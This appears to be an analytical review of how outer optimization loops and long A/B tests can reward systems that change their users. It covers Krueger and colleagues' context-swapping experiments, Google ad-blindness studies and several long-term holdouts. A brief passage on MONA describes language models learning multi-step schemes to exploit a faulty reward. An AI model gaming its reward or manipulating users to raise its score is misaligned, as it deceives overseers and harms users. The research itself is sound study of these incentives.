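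A correlation of this kind can make a short-sighted learner act as if it were far-sighted even without an outer loop. Q-learning, another reinforcement-learning method, keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. If cooperation and defection were equally common as previous moves, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But a learner that usually repeats its last move mostly records cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −1/2, so cooperating looks better. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero settled into cooperating most of the time. This result depended on a cooperative starting state and an invented memory of a defection that went badly. Without such a start, every run learned to defect.

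### A simulated news feed

To see whether the effect could matter for recommenders, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. That type of user then becomes more or less likely to return, depending on how much they liked the top article, and their interest in its topic grows. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Population-based training ran on 20 such learners with an interval of 10, selecting them by accuracy and copying weights but not adjusting settings. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 matching trials without it.

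The recommenders under the outer loop became accurate sooner. Their users' interests also changed faster and further, and the user base shifted faster. In many runs a single type of user dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

A better recommender might shift its users more simply because it is better, so the researchers also compared learners at equal accuracy. The outer loop was associated with more shift in both interests and user base above 60% accuracy, and with less shift below it. They infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. This comparison is weaker evidence than the two simple tests, because in the simulation a shift in users is one cause of high accuracy. The results also held only when the types of user were about equally common at the start and the user base changed faster than individual interests.

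### Context swapping

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through the copies of the environment so that no learner stays to benefit from its own changes. With $N$ learners, the one in copy 1 moves to copy 2 for the next step, the one in copy 2 moves to copy 3, and the one in copy $N$ moves to copy 1. If $N$ is larger than the interval between the outer loop's selections, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection.

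With context swapping, a learner in the prisoner's dilemma inherits another learner's previous move. In the formula for expected reward, $q$ then depends on the other learners and no longer on $p$, so cooperating lowers a learner's score again. Cooperating also helps a competitor, because the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, which makes it more likely that the outer loop will copy it. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level without an outer loop, and it stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

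In the news simulation, context swapping combined with population-based training had no significant effect on how fast or how far users shifted. Without population-based training, it mainly made the recommenders learn more slowly. Krueger and colleagues think the method is wrong for that setting because copies of a news site grow apart as their users change, whereas copies of the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the last move. The best recommendation on one copy of the site may therefore be a poor one on another.

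### Later work

There seems to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026, but a related field studies predictions that change their own data. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which someone optimizes and deploys a model, which changes the data, so the model is probably no longer the best one. Much of the field looks for models that perform well on the data that results from deploying them, which is the behavior Krueger and colleagues wanted to prevent.

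*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) comes close to their prediction test. It studies repeated forecasts of a yes-or-no event when each forecast influences the event. If the event has probability $\pi$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected squared error is

$$(f - \pi)^2 + \pi(1 - \pi)$$

An honest forecaster can shrink only the first term. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and it shrinks as $\pi$ moves toward 0 or 1. Minimizing the error on data that the forecasts themselves produce therefore gives up some accuracy now to make the event more predictable later, just as a guess above 0.5 did.

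In related work on language models, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*MONA*, 2025) found that short-sighted training prevented multi-step schemes for exploiting a faulty reward, but the schemes returned when the feedback on each step depended on later outcomes.

### From learners to users in an A/B test

Krueger and colleagues ran no A/B tests, so what follows is reasoning by analogy. In a product experiment, the version under test takes the place of the learner and the user that of the environment. The benefit of changing a user counts toward a version's results only if that version is still running when the user comes back.

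The answer depends on the unit of randomization, which is what the experimenter assigns at random. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (Li and Yu, 2024) describes two designs at YouTube. In a user experiment, each person stays in the same group, or arm, for the whole test. In a user-day experiment, each arm gets a new random set of users every day. When people stay in one arm, any changes in their habits affect that arm's score. When they are reassigned daily, they bring those changes to both arms alike, so the effects cancel out in the comparison. Daily reassignment is therefore a form of context swapping, and experimenters can measure user learning by comparing the two designs, as Google did with its cookie-day experiments.

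Suppose a new version of an app annoys people slightly and costs 0.2 visits per user per week at once. It also builds a habit of checking the app, which adds 0.1 visits a week for every earlier week of exposure. The effect in week $t$ is $-0.2 + 0.1(t-1)$, and the average over a test of $T$ weeks is

$$-0.2 + 0.05\,(T - 1)$$

| Test length | Same arm throughout: last week | Same arm throughout: average | Daily reassignment: average |
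|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| 5 weeks | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 12 weeks | +0.90 | +0.35 | −0.20 |

This version fails a two-week test but passes a twelve-week test and launches. The break-even point is five weeks. It fails a test of any length if users are reassigned to arms daily. If every user took part and spent half their days in each arm, habit would be adding about 0.55 weekly visits per person by week 12, but in both arms, so the difference between the arms would still reflect only the annoyance.

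In the notation of *Always-On Experimentation (2026)*, when effects carry over for $\ell$ rounds, a user's outcome depends on the list of versions they received in the current round and the previous $\ell$ rounds. A user experiment gives each user the same version every round, so all the entries in the list are the same. If users are instead randomly reassigned each day, the earlier entries are unrelated to today's version.

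Both mechanisms that Krueger and colleagues proposed have a counterpart here. Averaging visits over twelve weeks is like summing rewards over a long interval. Scoring only the last week is like population-based training at an interval of 1, and it favors the habit-forming version even more, by 0.90 visits, because users in that arm have built up the habit over the previous eleven weeks. In both cases, the model inside the app can optimize for the next click alone. A team could reveal an incentive that shorter tests had hidden just by extending its tests from two weeks to twelve.

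If a version loses $c$ visits immediately and adds $g$ a week in habit, it wins a test of $T$ weeks when $g$ exceeds $2c/(T-1)$. The weekly gain must be more than twice the initial loss in a two-week test, but only more than about 18% of it in a twelve-week test.

Companies have a good reason to lengthen tests, because harm can also be slow to appear. With the signs reversed, a version gains 0.2 visits at once and then loses 0.1 a week as people tire of it. Its average effect is +0.15 over two weeks and −0.35 over twelve, so only the long test would stop it. A longer test therefore helps a company reject designs that drive users away, but it also makes the company more likely to keep designs that hook them.

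Teams may choose the unit of randomization for reasons that have nothing to do with habits. Li and Yu show that the confidence interval after $T$ days, relative to the first day's, has a width of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T} + \rho\,\frac{T-1}{T}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between one user's behavior on different days. Daily active users is a strongly correlated metric, because people who came yesterday tend to come today. In a user experiment at YouTube, its interval shrank by only 24% over 14 days, compared with the 73% that fresh users every day would have brought. Data from before the test help a user experiment, but with $\rho = 0.6$ and a week of such data, daily reassignment still becomes more precise after 11 days. A team that switched to it for precision would also stop rewarding habits, perhaps without noticing. Other considerations favor user experiments, since moving people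 in and out of a new design can disorient them.

In practice, the measured effect of a change can depend on what the experimenter randomizes. *Designing Multi-Arm Experiments for Global Average Treatment Effects Under Partial Interference* (2021) compares two experiments on video playback at Facebook that differed only in the unit of randomization. When each video a person watched could get a different version, the measured effects on stalled playback were about one and a half times as large as when each person kept one version. Stalls are a technical matter and not a habit, so this doesn't confirm the reasoning above.

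### Where the analogy is weak

These experiments used toy environments. The prisoner's-dilemma player had one adjustable number. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift in interests into the news simulation, where interest in a topic always rises after exposure. The simulation therefore shows that an outer loop can speed up such a shift, but not how easily real people change. The same doubt applies to simulated recommenders with long-horizon reinforcement learning, because their users are also invented.

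A company's outer loop is also cruder than population-based training, which copied weights directly and selected among as many as 1,000 learners, often after every few steps. A product team usually compares one or two new versions with the current one, waits weeks for a noisy result, and mostly changes designs and settings. Launching a newly trained model does copy weights to everyone, but that happens far less often.

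The finding about short intervals does not carry over to A/B tests. In population-based training, a learner stays in its own environment from one selection to the next, so the effects of its behavior build up even when the interval is 1. A new A/B test normally reassigns users to arms, so both arms start with the same mix of habits, and a version gets credit only for what it changes before the test ends. Shorter tests allow more rounds of selection, but each round gives a version less credit for changing users' habits.

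Short tests also miss changes in who the users are. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a one-period test, which scores both algorithms on the existing user base because the new algorithm has not yet had time to affect who stays. Such a test would largely miss the incentive to drive away awkward users that appeared in the news simulation.

The habit example is unusual because its effect changes sign, which the experts whose views Sigerson and colleagues collected consider rare. More often, a version that builds habits will look good from the start and then look better, so a test of any length would lead to its launch. Real habits also level off. The same experts estimate that ranking effects on daily active users have a half-life of about a month, meaning that they take that long to reach half their eventual size. If the habit in the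 example started at the same pace but leveled off with a half-life of four weeks, the version would break even after about six weeks instead of five, and its average over twelve weeks would be +0.14 visits instead of +0.35.

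## How do experimenters measure lasting changes in users?

A new version of an app can raise visits because people respond differently to what is on the screen today, or because weeks of use have changed their habits. The second effect is called user learning, and an ordinary A/B test measures both effects together. Google's search-advertising team found ways to separate them, and researchers elsewhere have since tracked changes in users for months or years.

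### Novelty, primacy and user learning

Treatment effects often change during a test. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes two common patterns. In a novelty effect, people try a new feature because it is new and then lose interest, so the treatment effect shrinks. In a primacy effect, people take time to adopt the feature, so the treatment effect grows. The paper treats both as user learning and traces the idea to Thorndike's 1898 law of effect, which holds that good and bad outcomes shape the behavior that led to them.

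In one example from the msn.com homepage, Microsoft replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the page rose by 4.7%, clicks on the button by 28% and those on the button next to it by 27%. But the gain on the button shrank quickly from day to day. The researchers believe that people clicked expecting their usual web mail, tried the neighboring button to see whether it still worked, and gradually gave up. Microsoft stopped the test early. A team that looked only at total clicks might have launched a design that confused people.

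Experts disagree about how often novelty effects matter. Most of those whose views Sigerson and colleagues collected consider them common, and one platform ignores the first few days of every test. Others doubt that novelty would change many launch decisions.

Sadeghi and colleagues model the average of a metric in period $t$ as

$$\mu_t = a + b_t + (\tau + \delta_{t-t_0})\, I$$

where $a$ is a baseline, $b_t$ is whatever affects everyone in that period, such as a holiday, and $I$ is 1 for users who get the new version and 0 for the rest. Here $\tau$ stands for the direct effect alone. The learned effect $\delta_{t-t_0}$ depends on how long users have had the new version since period $t_0$, and it is zero in their first period. Subtracting the control group's average removes $a$ and $b_t$ but leaves the sum $\tau + \delta$.

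Experimenters can get $\delta$ from this sum by measuring how much the gap between the groups has grown since the first day, but only if the direct effect stays constant. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang report in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that it does not stay constant in search advertising, because seasons and other launches change it. Even small changes can be larger than the learned effect. The team found it practically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

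### Google's two designs

In this example, A is the old product and B is the new one, which shows more ads on each page of search results. The table gives invented figures for the share of ads that users click, depending on which version they get today and which they got for the past 90 days.

| | Gets A today | Gets B today |
|---|---|---|
| Got A for the past 90 days | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Got B for the past 90 days | 9.5% | 8.5% |

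An ordinary test compares the top left cell with the bottom right one. They differ by 1.5 points, but the test doesn't measure how much of that difference comes from user learning.

The post-period design works as follows:

1. Give both groups A for a while, to check that they behave alike.
2. Give one group B and the other A, for up to several months.
3. Give both groups A again and compare them.

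In the last step both groups get the same product, so any difference between them must come from what they got before. The left column of the table shows this comparison, with a learned effect of 9.5 − 10.0 = −0.5 points. The drawback is that the team learns nothing about this effect until the treatment ends.

The second design, cookie-cookie-day, uses the daily reassignment described earlier to give results while the experiment is still running. Google usually randomizes by cookie, an identifier that a website stores in a browser.

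1. Give one group of cookies B every day.
2. Each day, draw a new random set of cookies from a large pool that otherwise gets A, and give them B for that day only.
3. Compare the two groups every day.

Both groups get B on the day of the comparison, so the direct effect cancels in any season. The right column shows this comparison, and the learned effect is again −0.5 points (8.5 − 9.0).

Now suppose the direct effect was −1.3 points on the first day, because advertisers had few relevant ads for the extra slots, and had shrunk to −1.0 by day 90. The gap in the ordinary test would have grown from 1.3 to 1.5 points. Someone who attributed that growth to learning would have estimated the learned effect at 0.2 points instead of 0.5.

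A cookie-cookie-day comparison and a post-period can give different results. People who have tired of a new button click it less than newcomers do, and a cookie-cookie-day comparison shows this novelty effect. A post-period may not, because the button is gone. A post-period difference is therefore better evidence of a change in users that persists when the product changes, though it may fade as they get used to the old version again.

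Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to ad load (the number of ads shown) and ad ranking in this way. In each case users' willingness to click moved toward a new level, roughly along an exponential curve:

$$L(t) = L_\infty\,(1 - e^{-\beta t})$$

$L(t)$ is the learned effect after $t$ days, $L_\infty$ is the level it approaches, and $\beta$ is the learning rate. The ten curves had different final levels, but one learning rate fitted them all reasonably well. With $L_\infty = -0.6$ points and $\beta = 0.02$ per day, the learned effect reaches half its final size after $0.693/\beta \approx 35$ days. It is −0.15 points after two weeks and −0.50 after 90 days, so a two-week test would capture only a quarter of the final effect.

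Sadeghi and colleagues prefer the simpler method that the Google team rejected. They estimate the learned effect from an ordinary test as

$$\hat{\delta}_t = (T^t - T^1) - (C^t - C^1)$$

where $T^t$ and $C^t$ are the averages of the treatment and control groups in period $t$. This needs no extra groups, so each group is larger and the estimate is less noisy. They simulated a 14-day test with a true learning rate of 0.333 per day. Their method gave 0.339 with a standard error of 0.052. A version of Google's design that split users into many small groups gave 0.581 with a standard error of 2.107.

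Sadeghi and colleagues' method has to assume that the direct effect stays constant. They argue that large seasonal violations are rare, but in the invented example their formula would wrongly give −0.2. Both teams may be right about their own products, because the supply of ads changes from month to month while the position of a button does not. Both methods become less accurate when people delete their cookies, since they may then be assigned to a different group.

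### Ad blindness, and why Google showed fewer ads

The Google team studied ad blindness, a lasting fall in users' willingness to click ads, and its opposite, ad sightedness. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that both depend on the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good their landing pages were. Repeatedly seeing bad ads makes people click less, while good ads have the opposite effect.

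The team then built a model that predicts the learned effect of a new change from quality measures available in a short test. Each data point required a study of about three months, so the team had little training data and chose simple, interpretable models. The model predicted the effects of a fairly large class of changes to the ads system, but its data included no visual design changes, which the team found much harder to model. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) addresses the same forecasting problem using a large set of completed experiments.

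An accounting identity that Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, adapt from Google's work explains why learning matters for revenue:

$$\text{revenue} = \text{sessions} \times \frac{\text{ads}}{\text{session}} \times \frac{\text{clicks}}{\text{ad}} \times \frac{\text{price}}{\text{click}}$$

Suppose a company shows 10% more ads and the click rate per ad immediately drops by 4%. Revenue rises by 5.6%, so a two-week test looks like a success. If people then learn to click 5% less often and make 1% fewer visits, revenue ends up 0.7% below where it started.

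Google acted on such results. In 2011 it changed the formula that decides which search ads appear, and in what order, so that it included the long-run effect of showing an ad. It also cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues describe the results as positive for users and the business. Sigerson and colleagues note that the learned effects on mobile had still been growing after many weeks.

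In this case, measuring effects over a longer period made the product less irritating. But a layout that trained users to click ads they did not recognize as ads would also score well on a criterion that counts future willingness to click, as long as those users kept coming back.

### Radio, feeds and groups that adapt at different speeds

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a much longer test at Pandora, an American internet radio service. It covered almost 35 million listeners over 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups of about 1.8 million people each were assigned three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. A control group of 18 million got the usual schedule. Some slots went unsold and the test covered only mobile apps, so the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0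 ads an hour.

By the last month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening time by 2.1% and days of listening by 1.9%. A 1% increase in ad load cut listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% at the end. The weekly gaps between the groups took 12 to 15 months to mostly level off, so a test of a month or two could have understated the long-run effect by a factor of three. Sigerson and colleagues summarize the same data more cautiously, saying that effects after one year could be more than double those at two months. A second Pandora experiment, described in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, changed the ad load for over seven million users during 18 months. The effect on listening again took more than a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

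Pandora kept people in fixed groups and had no daily newcomers for comparison, so its figures combine direct and learned effects. The slow growth suggests learning, but departures could also contribute to it. If extra ads drive away the same small share of listeners every month, the gap between groups keeps widening even if the remaining listeners don't change their behavior. About 40% of the final drop came from people who did not listen at all that month, 42% from remaining listeners tuning in on fewer days, and 18% from fewer hours per day.

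Metrics that cover only active users can hide the fact that users are leaving. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) describes a case in which clicks per active user rise at first and end up unchanged, while total clicks fall because fewer users remain.

LinkedIn adapted Google's second design, using member accounts instead of cookies. It normally placed at least six posts between ads in its feed. For each minimum from three to nine posts, about a million members always had that spacing on their phones. Another group of about 50 million had it in 0.42% of their sessions and the usual spacing in the rest. Yan and colleagues measured learning as the relative difference in click rates between the group that always had the spacing and the group that had it occasionally. In the invented table above, that would be (8.5 − 9.0)/9.0, or −5.6%.

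After three months, LinkedIn members who saw more ads had learned to click them less, and those who saw fewer had learned to click them more. These learned effects were much smaller than the immediate ones, although most were still growing. Daily users at first reacted two to three times as strongly as people who had not visited for a month, but their reaction then stayed level while the dormant members slowly caught up. The number of people who liked, commented or otherwise interacted showed a learned effect, but the total number of interactions did not, because most come from active members. A company that watches only totals can therefore miss a change among its least active users.

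Some products show no slow build-up. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, asked 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension, which hid 82% of the ads for some of them. Those users spent only 6% more time on Facebook, and the effect on engagement stayed about the same over nineteen weeks, in line with the small response that Facebook's own nine-year experiment found. That is about 0.07% more time for each 1% fewer ads, which is close to Pandora's final figure, though the timing differed. Perhaps people notice at once when nearly all ads vanish but need months to notice one more ad an hour. A study of 1,810 people could also miss a slow change that is clear in a study of 35 million.

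### Did the user change, or what the recommender knew about the user?

The post-period design assumes that both groups get the same product once the treatment ends. With a personalized feed, the same software shows the two groups different content because the recommender has stored different data about them. The remaining difference between the groups then combines a change in the users with a change in the system's record of them.

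*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For a week in the spring of 2022, the platform promoted short clips in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. When someone in the treatment group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking formula gave these clips a small bonus until one appeared. About 18% of the treatment group received a clip, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers followed 100,000 users from each group.

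The campaign raised night-time use in the treatment group by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. After the bonus ended, total use remained 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, and night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The researchers estimate that seeing a clip raised night-time use by 93%. This percentage is inflated because they divided the increase by the average for all users, and people who open the app at 3 a.m. start from a higher level of night-time use.

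Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting gap mainly to the recommender. In their account, it had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to discover that they liked them. The campaign put one in front of them, they responded, and the system updated its picture of their tastes. Three findings support this:

- The mix of recommended videos shifted for the whole eight weeks after the campaign, and categories popular with fans of celebrity videos gained the most.
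- People also became more likely to watch what the feed offered, but this increase was spread over nearly all categories and did not follow the celebrity pattern. An advertising effect of the celebrities on viewers' tastes should have followed it.
- Live-stream viewing, which lies outside the short-video recommender, did not change.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. A recommender responds to behavior, so the feed would also have shifted if the users themselves had changed. Users may be more willing to watch because the videos match their tastes better or because they have become keener viewers, and the researchers concede that they can't fully rule out a stronger attachment to the platform. Games gained more of the feed (3.9%) than celebrity entertainment (0.6% after the campaign), which is odd if the system mainly learned about celebrities. The researchers also report that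 feeds shifted most for people with moderate earlier exposure to celebrity videos, as their theory predicts, but those differences are within statistical noise.

A cleaner test would separate changes in users from changes in the platform's records of them. After the campaign, the platform could give a random half of each group a feed computed from data stored before the campaign. Suppose treated users with updated records use the app 6% more at night than the control group, and treated users with old records use it 2% more. Changes in the users would then account for 2 points of the increase, and changes in their records for the other 4.

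When the browser extension in the Facebook study hid ads, Facebook kept supplying as many as before. But when the extension replaced people's ads with ads meant for others, Facebook began to supply less targeted ads, apparently because the users' reactions had changed its data. Time on the platform eventually fell by 13% in that group.

A team that bases launch decisions on retention doesn't distinguish between an effect that comes from a better record of the user and one that comes from a change in the user. A team that judged the sleep campaign by its effect on use would have kept it, although its stated purpose was to get people off the app. The distinction matters for judging manipulation because a better record may only help a platform find what someone already likes or has trouble resisting, while a change in the person is something the platform has done to them.

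### Lasting change and the user's own judgment

These experiments show that products change people's behavior durably, but a lasting change is not enough to count as manipulation. Of the four axes Carroll and colleagues use, the experiments bear most directly on incentive, because a company can profit from shaping users' behavior if the changes last.

They provide much less evidence about harm, because the same learned effect can be good or bad for the person. Someone who stops clicking irrelevant ads has learned something true about them. On msn.com, the recovery came from people learning what the new button did. If people learned to check an app every few minutes, the curve might be just as smooth. Google's learning measurements are also averages over many people, so an effect near zero could mean that some users gained a habit while others lost one.

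Experimenters also need separate evidence that users didn't notice a change. Pandora changed the number of ads gradually over six weeks in case listeners found a sudden increase jarring, which probably made the change harder to notice. But the listeners who got the most ads listened less, and more of them paid for the ad-free version, so the experiment gives little evidence that they had come to accept the interruptions.

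To find out whether users endorse a change, researchers have to measure something besides use. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked people how much money they would want for giving up Facebook for four weeks. Hiding the ads increased the time people spent there but did not change the amount they wanted. That amount is ambiguous, because a person with a strong habit might want a lot of money to break it and still wish they had never formed it. A more direct method would be to tell people in a post-period how their behavior had changed and ask whether they want to keep the change.

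## What do long-term holdouts show that short tests miss?

Studies of user learning usually follow one kind of change, such as showing more ads. A large product changes thousands of times a year, and few of those changes get their own study. Companies keep holdouts to find out whether a winning change keeps working and to measure the combined effect of all the winning changes.

### How companies build holdouts

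In the simplest holdout, a company launches one feature but keeps a small random group of users on the old version. Statsig's *Don't be a Holdout holdout* (2022), a guide from a company that sells testing software, recommends withholding the feature from 1% of users and comparing them with the other 99% after several months. It suggests this for notifications and app badges, whose effect may wear off, and for ads, whose effect may take months to appear. Sigerson and colleagues report that at least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for three months or more.

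A team's holdout covers everything the team launches over 6 to 12 months, and the team's score is the gap at the end between users who got those changes and users who didn't. A team scored this way has less reason to launch a change that tested well by luck, because the lucky gain won't show up again in the holdout.

The broadest holdouts cover all launches. Spotify's *cumulative holdback evaluation* describes withholding every new feature from the testing program from a group, typically 1% to 5% of users, for weeks or months. Etsy, an online marketplace, runs a test for each quarter that compares users on the current site with users on the site as it was before that quarter's changes.

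Long holdouts require engineers to keep old versions running and leave some users without improvements, so companies tend to reserve them for their most important changes. A small holdout is also imprecise. Suppose a service has 100 million users. An ordinary test with 10 million people in each group has a variance proportional to $1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2$, counting users in millions. A 1% holdout compares 1 million people with 99 million, which gives $1/1 + 1/99 = 1.01$ and a standard error about 2.2 times as large. If the ordinary test has a standard error of 0.05%, as in the earlier example of a thousand tests, the holdout's is 0.11%. That is much smaller than the 5.4% total gain from 83 launches, but larger than the average gain of 0.065% per launch.

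Running a test for longer introduces its own errors. For example, users delete their cookies, and the people who still use a product after a year are not a random sample of those who started. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) warns that these errors may affect a long-run result more than the change under test does.

### Why the gains don't add up

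Suppose a company launches ten changes in a year, each with a measured gain of 1%. The sum is 10%, but a holdout might show only 4.2%. Because of the winner's curse, the true gains may average 0.7%, which brings the total to 7%. If three changes lose their effect as the novelty wears off, 4.9% remains. If two of the other seven are reminders that bring back the same people, together they may add only as much as one, which leaves 4.2%.

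Spotify notes that interactions between changes may also make their combined effect much larger than the sum of their separately measured effects. The winner's curse, by contrast, inflates that sum on average. Mudd and colleagues consider repeating experiments on a large scale prohibitively expensive, but a holdout in effect repeats all the winning experiments once, together.

Public figures on the gap between short-test and long-term holdout results are scarce. Shopify keeps holdouts for several years and, according to Lenny's Newsletter, has found that 30% to 40% of experiments with positive short-term results have no long-term impact. That figure doesn't separate gains that faded from gains that were never real. Etsy monitors the gap between the combined effect of its changes and the sum of their individual effects, because a large gap can reveal weaknesses in how its teams test.

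When changes win by luck, no particular trait is selected for, as in the breeding arithmetic. But a change that won because it was new, or because it fooled people for two weeks, had a real effect on users. Tests can therefore select for novelty and deception, and the company keeps the design after the effect has faded.

### Four results that changed sign

If a gain fades, the decision to launch was still harmless. In a few cases, though, the effect changed sign, so a short test would have led the company to the wrong decision. Sigerson et al. and Cunningham et al. collect the best-known examples.

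| Company | Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook | Removed some quality terms from the feed ranking for a random group | After a month, impressions were up about 0.4% | After two years, overall activity was lower |
| YouTube | Ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | By three months, watch time had recovered and exceeded the holdout's |
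| Bing | Deliberately made search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their queries | People came back less often |

The Bing case has the clearest mechanism. Searches per user equal visits per user times searches per visit. Suppose someone makes 4 visits a week with 2 searches each, for a total of 8. With worse results they need 2.3 searches per visit. Their weekly total rises 15% to 9.2 while their visits stay at 4, so a team sees a gain only if it counts searches. Over the following months the user loses confidence in Bing and cuts back to 3.4 visits a week, which brings the total down to 7.8, slightly below where it started.

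Notifications may work in a similar way. Each one brings some people back immediately, so sending fewer reduces visits at once, while any gain in people's trust that notifications are worth opening comes slowly. Instagram has more recently cut the number of notifications it sends each day too. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that ranks repetitive notifications lower, and reports that people clicked on a larger share of the notifications they received. This is weaker evidence than the year-long Facebook test, because dropping the least interesting notifications automatically raises the click rate. If someone clicks 2 of 10 notifications and the app drops 5 that would together have received half a click on average, the rate rises from 20% to 30% even though the person clicks less.

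Facebook called the group with fewer quality terms the "minimal integrity holdout". Quality terms are the parts of a ranking formula that raise or lower a post for its quality, regardless of who is viewing it. Removing the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" had the biggest impact. The one-month figure comes from an internal document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, so the size of the later decline is unclear. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, also lists a leaked document titled "Maximum Integrity Holdout", so Facebook apparently tried the opposite too.

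In all four cases, the design that pestered people, baited them or wasted their time looked better at first. In the breeding model, the correlation between manipulativeness and the metric can therefore be positive after a month and negative after two years. A company that selects on the two-year result would then be selecting against manipulativeness.

### How often does the sign change?

The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that such reversals are rare. They also thought that public accounts overstate them, since a reversal makes a better story than a stable effect. Several company records support this. Netflix reviewed 200 A/B tests and found that in 95% of them, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant result in one direction had later become significant in the other.

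More often, effects seem to shrink without changing sign. When Pinterest added badges, daily active users rose by 7%, but the gain eventually fell to 2.5% in a test that ran for over a year. A team that had launched the badges after two weeks would have overestimated the lasting gain almost threefold but still made the right decision for its metric.

Long tests of chronological feeds also show a lasting drop in use. Twitter kept a random group on a chronological feed from 2016, and according to a paper published six years later, that group still saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. In a shorter Facebook test of a partly chronological feed, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have run such tests for months or years, and that use and retention were always substantially lower.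 If people eventually tired of ranked feeds and came to prefer chronological ones, these holdouts should have shown it.

The evidence that reversals are rare has gaps, though. Netflix compared results at two weeks with results at two months, but all three dated reversals in the table took more than two months to appear. Microsoft's standard was strict, because noisy tests seldom produce two significant results in a row, regardless of the true effects. Teams also tend to stop a test early when its effect is very large or obviously bad, so the tests that run for a year are unrepresentative. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

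Even if reversals are rare overall, they are concentrated in a few kinds of change. The experts named changes to signals of content quality, some pricing tests, and aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave. Most proposals at a large platform involve none of these, so even if the overall rate is 5%, it could be much higher among changes that trade quality for clicks. Those changes are also the most likely to raise suspicions of manipulation. A two-week result is probably a good guide to the sign of the long-term effect for an average test of a button or layout, but a poor one for a test that lets more clickbait into a feed.

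### Effects that reach both groups

A holdout measures the difference between two groups, so it can't detect anything that affects both equally. Cunningham and colleagues note that the chronological-feed tests measured effects only on viewers, not on the people who write the posts or on the viewers' friends.

Suppose a new ranking directly raises each viewer's use by 1%. It also rewards angry posts, so creators write more of them, and the angrier tone lowers everyone's use by 2%. People in the holdout follow the same creators, so their use also falls by 2%. Comparing the two groups shows a gain of 1%, although use among people with the new ranking has fallen by 1% since the launch. Running the holdout longer makes this error larger, because creators need time to adapt.

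Twitter's chronological group is therefore weak evidence of what a fully chronological Twitter would be like, because its members read posts by people who were writing for an audience with ranked feeds. Facebook's test without quality terms may have understated the damage for the same reason. Publishers of clickbait were still earning little from everyone outside the group, so they had no new reason to produce more of it. If Facebook had removed the terms for all users, publishers might have produced more clickbait and people might have left sooner.

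Meta also runs tests that hold out content instead of users. Meta's *integrity holdouts* explains that the company exempts a small subset of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to measure what enforcement achieves. Because the design compares posts rather than users, it cannot show how months of exposure change a person.

One remedy is to assign whole clusters of connected people to the same version. Friends then mostly share a version, so their effects on each other count toward that version's result. This works less well for popular creators, who have followers in every cluster.

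### Treatments that keep changing

Products also change during a long test. In a holdout from all launches, the treatment is whatever version the company's other users have at the time. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the result after a year is therefore the effect of a long sequence of versions. The comparison does not show which changes in that sequence mattered.

This makes the two-year Facebook result harder to interpret. People may have slowly tired of the clickbait that attracted them in the first month. But Facebook's feed and its publishers also changed over those two years, and the later decline may have come from a combination of conditions that did not exist when the test began. YouTube's recovery took only three months, so there was less time for such changes to affect it.

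Algorithms that learn from their users change even when engineers don't change the code. If both versions in a test train on everyone's data, each learns partly from behavior that the other produced. Companies can keep the data separate, but then the tested algorithm trains on less data than it would after launch and may behave differently.

A wide holdout is good for checking whether a company's launches have had any combined effect, but poor for choosing among designs, because it produces perhaps one number a year for hundreds of decisions. It probably influences the product mostly through teams' goals. A team whose results will be checked against a holdout in December has a reason to avoid gains that it expects to disappear by then.

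### What Facebook is worth without ads

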